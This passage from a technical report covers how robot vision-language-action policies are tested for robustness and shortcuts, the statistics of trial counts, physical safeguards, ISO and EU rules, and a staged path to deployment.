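The other benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus*, mainly tests new values of a factor, such as a camera angle that no demonstration used. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested ten models while varying seven factors, then built a benchmark of 10,030 task variants. The table shows their initial results, giving the average drop in success rate across all ten models (in percentage points) and the success rates of three of them (in per cent).

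| What changes | Average loss | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 66.4 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
| Image noise | 40 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| Object layout | 30 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
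| Background | 23 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 |

π0-FAST, which outputs tokens, copes far better with a new viewpoint than π0, which does not. The two models' earlier training may have differed in other ways, but the result is hard to square with the idea that tokens tie a policy more closely to the camera angle.

A policy can lose little success on a changed test without understanding the scene or the instruction. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning does not affect a policy that ignores language. To check whether policies were following instructions, Fei and colleagues changed the requested object, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. OpenVLA-OFT, which had lost relatively little success when instructions were reworded, did particularly badly.

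Changes in lighting reduced success by only about ten percentage points for several models. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials, but success was close to zero once the wrist camera was black too. The models evidently withstood the changes in lighting partly because the wrist camera's close-up view was still usable, so a robot without a wrist camera might not withstand them.

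The layout score combines the effects of adding unfamiliar objects to the scene and moving the target. Adding objects did little harm to π0, π0-FAST and three other models, whereas moving the target lowered success sharply. Fei and colleagues conclude that models memorise positions instead of learning what the objects are. The models plausibly do memorise positions, but a moved target also requires a movement they haven't practised, and a success rate can't show whether the arm went to the old position or reached the new one but failed there.

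Newer models lose much less on this benchmark. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% on LIBERO and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, the latter 2.1 points above π0.5, the best of the other models in its comparison. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0% and 82.5%, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.8% and 80.0% for a model called ABot-M0. Viewpoint changes remain difficult, and ΔWAM succeeds in only 60.9% of trials that test them. Averages also depend on how severe the changes are. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 80.4% at the easiest of the benchmark's five levels and 53.3% at the hardest.

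A model can also score higher because it was trained on the kinds of change that the benchmark contains. Fei and colleagues used their own software to generate over 20,000 additional trajectories and fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with changed viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor to LIBERO-PRO from the same group, later tested models on a different set of changes. Models with this extra training averaged 59.2%, and models without it averaged 59.3%. The fine-tuning apparently made models better at handling one benchmark's changes but not more robust in general, so a developer should keep some kinds of change out of training and reserve them for the final test.

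### Changes in combination and during a task

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests 17 policies on eight tasks. It includes 22 changes made before the task starts and 20 made while the robot is moving, such as a shifted target or a failed camera. The changes made before the start lowered average success by 25 to 42 points, depending on the policy, and those made during the task lowered it by 17 to 32 points.

Reporting a policy's loss in points together with its original score is safer than reporting either alone, because the loss means little without the score it started from. π0 had the smallest loss from changes made at the start, 25.1 points, but it succeeded in only 38.6% of the changed trials because it had succeeded in only 63.8% of the original ones. MolmoAct2 lost 26.0 points and still succeeded in 71.2%. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), another recent benchmark, compares each policy with its own result in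 unchanged scenes on the same evaluation software.

The effect of a change can depend on when it happens. LingBot-VA, which predicts how the scene will develop as well as what to do, succeeded in 56.7% of trials when the target location for the object was changed from the start of the trial, but in only 29.2% when it was changed midway. Camera changes showed the opposite pattern, with 6.3% success when the change was present from the start and 60.8% when it came midway. A late camera change may be an easier test because the policy has already done part of the task.

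To test whether policies use what they see after a change, the researchers froze the camera image just before the change. When the target moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of trials with live images and in none with frozen ones. In undisturbed trials, its success rate was about 51 percentage points higher with live images. The small drop in the moved-target trials does not show that the policy ignores new images, because a policy that nearly always fails can't do much worse. Recording where the gripper closed would be more informative.

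Some policies that handle two changes separately fail when both occur together. For one pair of changes, π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of trials with one change alone and 92.5% with the other alone. If the two caused failures independently, it should have succeeded in about 65% of trials with both, but it succeeded in only 12.5%. The other four policies in this test fell to between 9 and 13%. With eight evaluation tasks, scores that close to one in eight could mean that one task stayed easy while the other seven became nearly impossible. The averages alone cannot show whether the problem lies in the policies or in that particular combination.

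None of LIBERO-Pro2.0's changes alter the goal of a task, and its reworded instructions keep the same meaning. A policy that always does the usual task in a scene could therefore score well on much of the benchmark. A tester who suspects this shortcut has to ask for a different task in the same scene.

### How many trials are enough

A robot that succeeds in 16 of 20 trials has a measured success rate of 80%, but its true rate may be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates compatible with the result. For n trials with a measured rate p, its ends are

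[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table shows how slowly the range narrows when the measured rate stays at 80%.

| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 58 to 92% |
| 40 of 50 | 67 to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 74 to 85% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77 to 82% |

Twenty trials can reveal a strong shortcut. In the camera example, the robot followed the cue in 12 of 20 trials, which puts the true rate between 39 and 78%. But twenty trials are far too few to show that a remedy has raised success from 75 to 80%.

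For rare failures, the useful question is how large the failure rate could be if the tester saw none. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of n independent successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper 95% bound of

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a model completes 100 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3%. With only 20 such trials, the bound is 14%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

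These bounds apply only to conditions like those in the test. A hundred successes with the spoon on the left don't bound the failure rate with the spoon on the right. The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 100 trials consist of ten repetitions in each of ten scenes, and the policy always succeeds or always fails in a given scene. There are then only ten independent observations, and the bound is 26% instead of 3%. LIBERO-Plus derives its 10,030 variants from 40 tasks, so its averages are less certain than they would be if the trials were independent.

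Two policies are easier to compare if they face the same starting scenes. The tester can then ignore scenes where both succeed or both fail and count those where only one succeeds. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) used 1,506 shared LIBERO-Plus tasks to compare its method, JAM, with a baseline. With one backbone, JAM alone succeeded on 71 of the tasks with changed viewpoints and the baseline alone on 9, a gap too large to plausibly be chance. With another backbone, the counts were 31 and 28, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

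If a team tests 15 independent conditions and counts any result that chance would produce one time in twenty as a finding, it has a 54% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong. If a developer tries several settings and reports the best, its score will tend to be too high. Emukpere and colleagues reported the best of several settings for each set of object positions, which makes their low scores with objects placed anywhere even more convincing. Someone claiming a success should repeat the chosen setting on new trials.

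### Simulators, shared robots and video models

Hundreds of crossed trials on a real arm take days, because somebody has to reset the scene after each one. A simulator resets automatically and can put each object in exactly the same place for every policy, but its physics and images may differ from those of a real kitchen.

Li, Hsu and colleagues built SIMPLER to reduce the differences between simulation and the real world, and described it in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024). They placed simulated objects in front of photographs of the real background and adjusted the simulated arm to move like the real one. Success rates in SIMPLER correlated strongly with those on real robots, and the simulator reproduced the policies' sensitivity to several changes in the scene.

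A strong correlation means that the simulator tends to rank policies correctly, but the simulated and real scores can still differ. If three policies succeed in 80, 60 and 40% of real trials and in 40, 30 and 20% of simulated ones, the correlation is perfect, but every simulated score is half the real one. Results that agree in ordinary scenes can also differ in crossed tests, because a policy could follow a shadow or reflection in the real kitchen that the simulator does not draw.

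RoboArena's paired trials use real robots of one type. Evaluators choose their own scenes and tasks and do not know which policy is which. Their choices cover more variety than one laboratory could, but they do not systematically test different combinations of cues, and they seldom know which cues appeared together in each policy's training data. A low rank can show that a policy is weak but not why. RoboDojo, a 2026 benchmark that LIBERO-Pro2.0 cites, combines simulated and real tests in one framework.

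Google DeepMind has tried a third approach, using its video generator Veo as the simulator. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the company trained Veo to predict what a robot's cameras would show after each movement. The policy receives the generated images and produces the next movement, so no real arm has to move. A tester can add an object or replace the background by editing the first image, without building a new scene.

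The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of Gemini Robotics on five tasks. The system predicted which versions would do better and which kinds of change would harm their performance most. It is more convincing for ranking policies and finding likely failures than for measuring exact success rates. A video model has no explicit physics, so it can show a gripper lifting a spoon that would slip in reality. Because it learned from recordings, it may also have learned some of the same correlations as the policy under test. If spoons always ended up on towels in its training videos, it might show the spoon on a towel even after a poor grasp.

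In a simulated test for shortcuts, the arm's first choice of object is likely to be more reliable than the final outcome, because it depends less on friction and contact. A tester can run the full set of crossed conditions in a simulator or video model, then use the real arm to repeat every condition in which the policy followed a cue and a random sample of those it passed. The random sample can reveal shortcuts that the simulator missed, which repeating only the failures would not.

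## From test results to a decision to deploy

Crossed tests measure how often a policy follows a misleading cue. The decision to let a robot work near people also depends on what the robot does when its policy follows such a cue, and on what else in the machine can stop it. Engineers combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place.

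### Why a success rate is not a safety case

Suppose two policies each do 1,000 tasks a month at a kitchen counter. Policy A succeeds in 95% of them and stands still in the rest. Policy B succeeds in 98%, but in the other 2% it picks up a knife that lies where the spoon used to be. A leaves 50 tasks undone, and B swings a knife through the kitchen 20 times. To compare them, a developer has to weight each outcome by its harm:

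expected harm per task = Σᵢ pᵢhᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and hᵢ is the harm it does. If an undone task counts as 1 and a moving knife as 1,000, A scores 0.05 and B scores 20.

Averages are especially misleading when a policy has learned a shortcut, because its failures cluster. Suppose a policy fetches a spoon by reaching for the place where the spoon was in the demonstrations. If 2% of kitchens keep a knife there, the policy can succeed in 98% of all tasks and still fail every time in those kitchens.

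A robot can also look competent while doing the wrong task. When Fang and colleagues asked OpenVLA-OFT for a different task, it usually completed the familiar one, and someone watching only for jerky or hesitant motion could easily miss such a failure.

### Can anyone verify physical reasoning?

In a position paper of June 2026, Chen, Manchester and Chen (*Position*, 2026) argue that success rates cannot show whether a VLA model understands the physics of its task. They split what a policy needs into semantic information z_sem, such as which object is the cup, and physical information z_phys, such as the cup's mass and friction. The backbone supplies z_sem. Anyone who credits the backbone with skill at manipulation has to assume that

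π(a | z_sem, z_phys) ≈ π(a | z_sem),

or in words, that physical information hardly changes the right action.

They dispute this assumption because VLMs learn from still images and text, which do not contain the consequences of a robot's actions, and because pictures often don't show mass or friction. A full steel bottle looks just like an empty one, but it needs a firmer grip. More web data of the same kind would not change this.

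Chen and colleagues then describe three gaps in current tests. A success rate does not show whether a robot succeeded because it understood the task, because it could handle the object, or because the test resembled its training data. It also does not show where an ability came from, because an object that is new to the robot data may have appeared in the web data. Finally, benchmarks include only feasible instructions, so they cannot show whether fine-tuning has destroyed a VLM's ability to recognise an impossible or unsafe request. They warn that high scores can therefore create false confidence that a robot is ready for deployment.

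The argument is narrower than the paper's full title, which states that VLA models "cannot be verified to perform physical reasoning". Chen and colleagues limit the claim to current tests and propose better ones. For example, a tester could ask for "the heavier cup" and score separately whether the robot chooses the right cup and whether it lifts the cup properly. Tests for shortcuts already partly separate the two when they record where the gripper closes, but they seldom vary an object's weight.

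The premise about still images is true of the backbone before robot training, but demonstrations show movements and their consequences, so a finished VLA model may have learned some physics from them. The paper also cites as evidence a doubtful limitation of RT-2, that larger backbones do not succeed more often. The largest PaLI-X version did much better than the small one under new conditions.

A developer could accept the whole argument and still deploy a robot, because deployment requires a bound on harm, not proof of reasoning. The probability of harm in one task is

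p_harm = p_danger × p_miss,

where p_danger is the probability that the policy makes a dangerous movement and p_miss is the probability that the safeguards then fail to prevent the harm. If nobody can verify p_danger, the developer can set it to 1 and ask whether p_miss alone is low enough. A factory does this when it puts a robot behind a fence with a gate that cuts the power.

This reply works well for collisions, where speed and force largely determine the damage, but poorly when the harm depends on the object. A robot that gently hands a child bleach instead of juice exceeds no force limit, so p_miss is close to 1 and safety depends on the policy. The developer then needs direct evidence that the policy chooses the right object, or must keep bleach out of the robot's reach.

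### Action hallucination

Some model outputs are physically invalid. In *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, Soh and Lim (2026) call an action that violates physical laws or constraints an "action hallucination". Examples include driving the arm into a solid obstacle or beyond its joint limits. A "plan hallucination" is a sequence of actions that violates a constraint or fails to reach the goal. A smooth reach for the wrong object would pass a check for action hallucinations because it is physically valid, but it is a plan hallucination because it fails to reach the goal.

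Soh and Lim show that some action hallucinations are unavoidable with flow matching and diffusion, because the movement varies continuously with the starting noise. If some noise values send the arm to the left of a cup and others to the right, some values in between send it into the cup.

How often this happens depends on how steeply the output changes. Suppose that near the middle the arm's sideways position is a = Lz, where z follows a standard normal distribution, and that the cup blocks every position within a distance W of the middle. The arm then hits the cup with probability

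H = 2Φ(W/L) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With W = 5 cm and L = 50 cm, H is 8%. If the output changes ten times as steeply, H falls to 0.8%.

If the policy covers both sides and its output is continuous, more data cannot bring the rate to exactly zero, but an output that changes steeply enough can make it very small. A policy can avoid the problem by always going left or by first making a discrete choice between left and right. Soh and Lim suggest discrete tokens as one way to make that choice. Tokens therefore have an advantage over purely continuous outputs here, although a head that predicts all tokens independently can still mix the two routes.

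Contact also makes hallucinations likely, because the valid actions, such as those that push a peg into a hole, lie within a small tolerance δ of a thin set. If contact constrains three of an action's seven numbers, halving δ shrinks the valid region to about an eighth of its size. The policy must then concentrate its outputs about eight times as densely to succeed as often. Flow matching can do this gradually, in a number of steps that grows only with log(1/δ). This may help explain why generating a movement in several steps works well.

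Small errors also add up over a long task. If a task takes 100 actions and each has at most a 99% chance of making the necessary progress, the robot finishes in at most 37% of attempts.

A verifier, a program that checks plans before the robot executes them, helps only if it rarely accepts invalid plans. Suppose a planner proposes up to 20 plans and executes the first one the verifier accepts. The verifier accepts 90% of valid plans and 1% of invalid ones. The table shows the results if the proposals are independent of each other.

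| Proposals that are valid | Executes a valid plan | Executes an invalid plan | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 1% | 15% | 17% | 68% |

On the harder task, the robot executes more invalid plans than valid ones, even though the verifier accepts only one in a hundred invalid plans. If the system proposes more plans of the same quality, the robot finishes more tasks but also executes more invalid plans. Soh and Lim recommend using the verifier's feedback to improve later proposals and dividing long tasks into shorter ones, with a check after each.

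Their main results assume a policy that knows the true state of the world. Shortcuts and poor vision cause further errors.

### Safeguards that do not depend on the policy

A safeguard is independent of the policy if it works whatever the policy outputs. For example, a motor controller can cap speed and force, and a scanner can stop the arm when someone approaches. Reducing speed is particularly effective because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s has a sixteenth of the energy it would have at 1 m/s.

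A protective stop also has to begin early enough to avoid a collision. Suppose the arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². It travels 0.2 m and stops after 0.3 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers about 0.5 m in that time, so the stop has to begin while they are at least 0.7 m apart. If the reaction takes a full second instead of 0.1 because a large model has to analyse video, the distance rises to about 3 m.

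| Safeguard | What it limits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and force limits | damage from a collision | a slow movement with a knife or hot liquid |
| Protective stop | contact with a person the sensor detects | a person hidden from the sensor, or a wrong object when nobody is near |
| Restricted workspace | where the arm can go | a wrong object inside the workspace |
| Failure detection | unusual images or movements | a familiar movement at the wrong moment |

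Failure detectors need particular caution because a detector trained on successful trials may miss errors caused by a shortcut. It raises an alarm when an image or movement looks unfamiliar, but a shortcut produces a familiar movement, often in a familiar scene. A separate model could instead compare the object in the gripper with the one in the instruction, but it would need its own crossed tests because it may have learned the same correlations as the policy.

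Some robots are dangerous to stop. A fixed arm can usually brake and hold its position, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

### Standards and law in late 2026

The main safety standard for industrial robot arms is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Part 1, *Robotics* (ISO, 2025), treats the robot as an incomplete machine because the hazards also depend on its tools, task and surroundings. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the complete application and the cell in which the robot works. The changes to Part 1 include clearer requirements for functional safety, a test of maximum force for one class of robot and new cybersecurity requirements (ANSI, *ISO 10218-1:2025*). According to The Robot Report, Part 1 now also contains rules for robots that share a workspace with people, which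 were previously in a separate document. Part 1 does not apply to household, healthcare or public-facing robots.

Existing ISO standards do not fully cover humanoids and other robots that must actively balance. MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1* explains that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and that ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not cover factories. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for robots that actively balance, but the text is still a committee draft and covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Novanta, which takes part in the work, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so publication before mid-2028 seems unlikely. Robot Today claims that China already has a complete national standard for humanoids.

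ISO is also updating its 12-year-old requirements for personal care robots. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the proposal covers hazard identification and risk assessment but includes no limits or test methods. A company could therefore follow it without measuring how often its robot picks up the wrong object.

EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, confirms that a new EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the Machinery Directive remains in force. IBF Solutions reports that the EU recognised both parts of ISO 10218:2025 as harmonised standards under that directive on 7 September 2026. Authorities presume that a machine built to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

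The AI Act was going to apply its rules for high-risk AI to machinery already covered by the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of this overlap. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full, and manufacturers may rely on suitable standards for the AI Act.

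It is unclear whether a VLA model that moves an arm will count as high-risk. The amended AI Act does not count AI used solely for automation or convenience as a safety component, but it does count AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A model that could swing a knife at someone seems to fall into the second group. However, the law's explanatory text stresses the provider's declared purpose.

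High-risk status also depends on whether the machine needs an independent safety assessment. The European Parliament's summary of the Machinery Regulation lists six categories of machinery that need one, and only two involve AI. Both concern machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. A robot that uses a fixed VLA model for its tasks and a conventional scanner for safety may fall outside both, even if the model often chooses the wrong object.

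### What developers publish

In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 system, a reasoning model called ER 2 plans the task and calls on a VLA model to carry out each step. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a safety test of whether such a reasoning model refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. She also reports that ER 2 can bring the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close. This stop does not depend on the VLA model, but ER 2 is also a learned model, so a developer would still need to show that it detects people reliably and in time.

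An earlier benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, from *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, tests whether models can recognize physical danger, for example that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand a child hot coffee. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, reports that every major model tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, violated constraints in at least 30% of cases that required combining information about the robot's limits, physics and images. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

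Other tests also found weak safety judgement. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that the most cautious of eight agents in the SafeAgentBench benchmark refused only 10% of explicitly hazardous tasks. It adds that many agents recognise a hazard but still plan unsafely. Similarly, π0.5 can locate an object and still send the arm elsewhere.

These benchmarks mostly test decisions, not the movements that follow. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) finds that tests are missing for faults at set moments, moving disturbances and the full response time on real robots. *ARC* adds that ASIMOV-Agentic does not certify a complete system or determine what a robot may do at a particular site. The benchmarks can also miss errors caused by learned shortcuts. The reasoning model may approve the safe request "fetch the mug", and a shortcut may then lead the VLA model to pick up the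 knife. Only a test of both models together on a robot can detect this error.

Google's reported 96% success at Mercedes-Benz factories suggests that its later model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, is useful there. A safety case would also need to describe what happened in the other 4% of attempts and how close people were to the robot.

### A staged procedure

The procedure in the table is based on the evidence on shortcuts, safeguards and law, and is not an existing standard. Each stage gives the robot more freedom, and the last column lists the evidence that should be required before that stage begins.

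| Stage | What the robot may do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | nothing in the real world | lists of possible hazards and of cues linked to tasks in the training data |
| Closed cell | handle harmless objects with nobody within reach | crossed tests in simulation, and limits on speed, force and workspace that hold against the worst command the software can send |
| Supervised trial | work near trained staff who can stop it | crossed tests on the real robot, with wrong choices graded by harm, and measured stopping distances |
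| Limited service | do listed tasks with listed objects at one site | crossed tests in that site's layout, a supervised record with an upper bound on severe failures, and legal conformity |
| Wider service | take on new tasks, objects or sites | new crossed tests for whatever changes, and records of accidents, near misses and human interventions |

For the closed cell, testers should check the safeguards without relying on the policy to produce an unsafe command. They can replace its output with a command to move at full speed towards the edge of the workspace and confirm that the controller blocks it. For the supervised trial, they can place a harmless copy of a knife where the spoon used to be. If the gripper closes on the copy, the robot should not work with real knives, however high its average success rate.

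A developer should convert each upper bound on a failure rate into the number of failures it allows at the site. If the bound on dangerous grasps is 0.1% of tasks, a robot that does 500 tasks a day could make an average of one every two days. The safeguards must make such a grasp harmless, or the dangerous objects must be kept out of the robot's reach.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), exempts machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, so it may not apply to the closed cell. After a robot enters service, a software change can count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a hazard that requires new guards or protective devices.

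A robot that gets new weights, a moved camera or an unfamiliar set of objects should return to the earliest stage whose evidence no longer applies, even when the law does not require a new assessment. If someone moves the camera to the other side of the counter, for example, the stopping distance stays the same, but the crossed tests with the old view no longer show which object the arm will choose. If the robot grasps a dangerous object by mistake even once, it should stop working unsupervised, even if nobody was hurt, until the developer has found the cause and repeated the test that should have revealed it.
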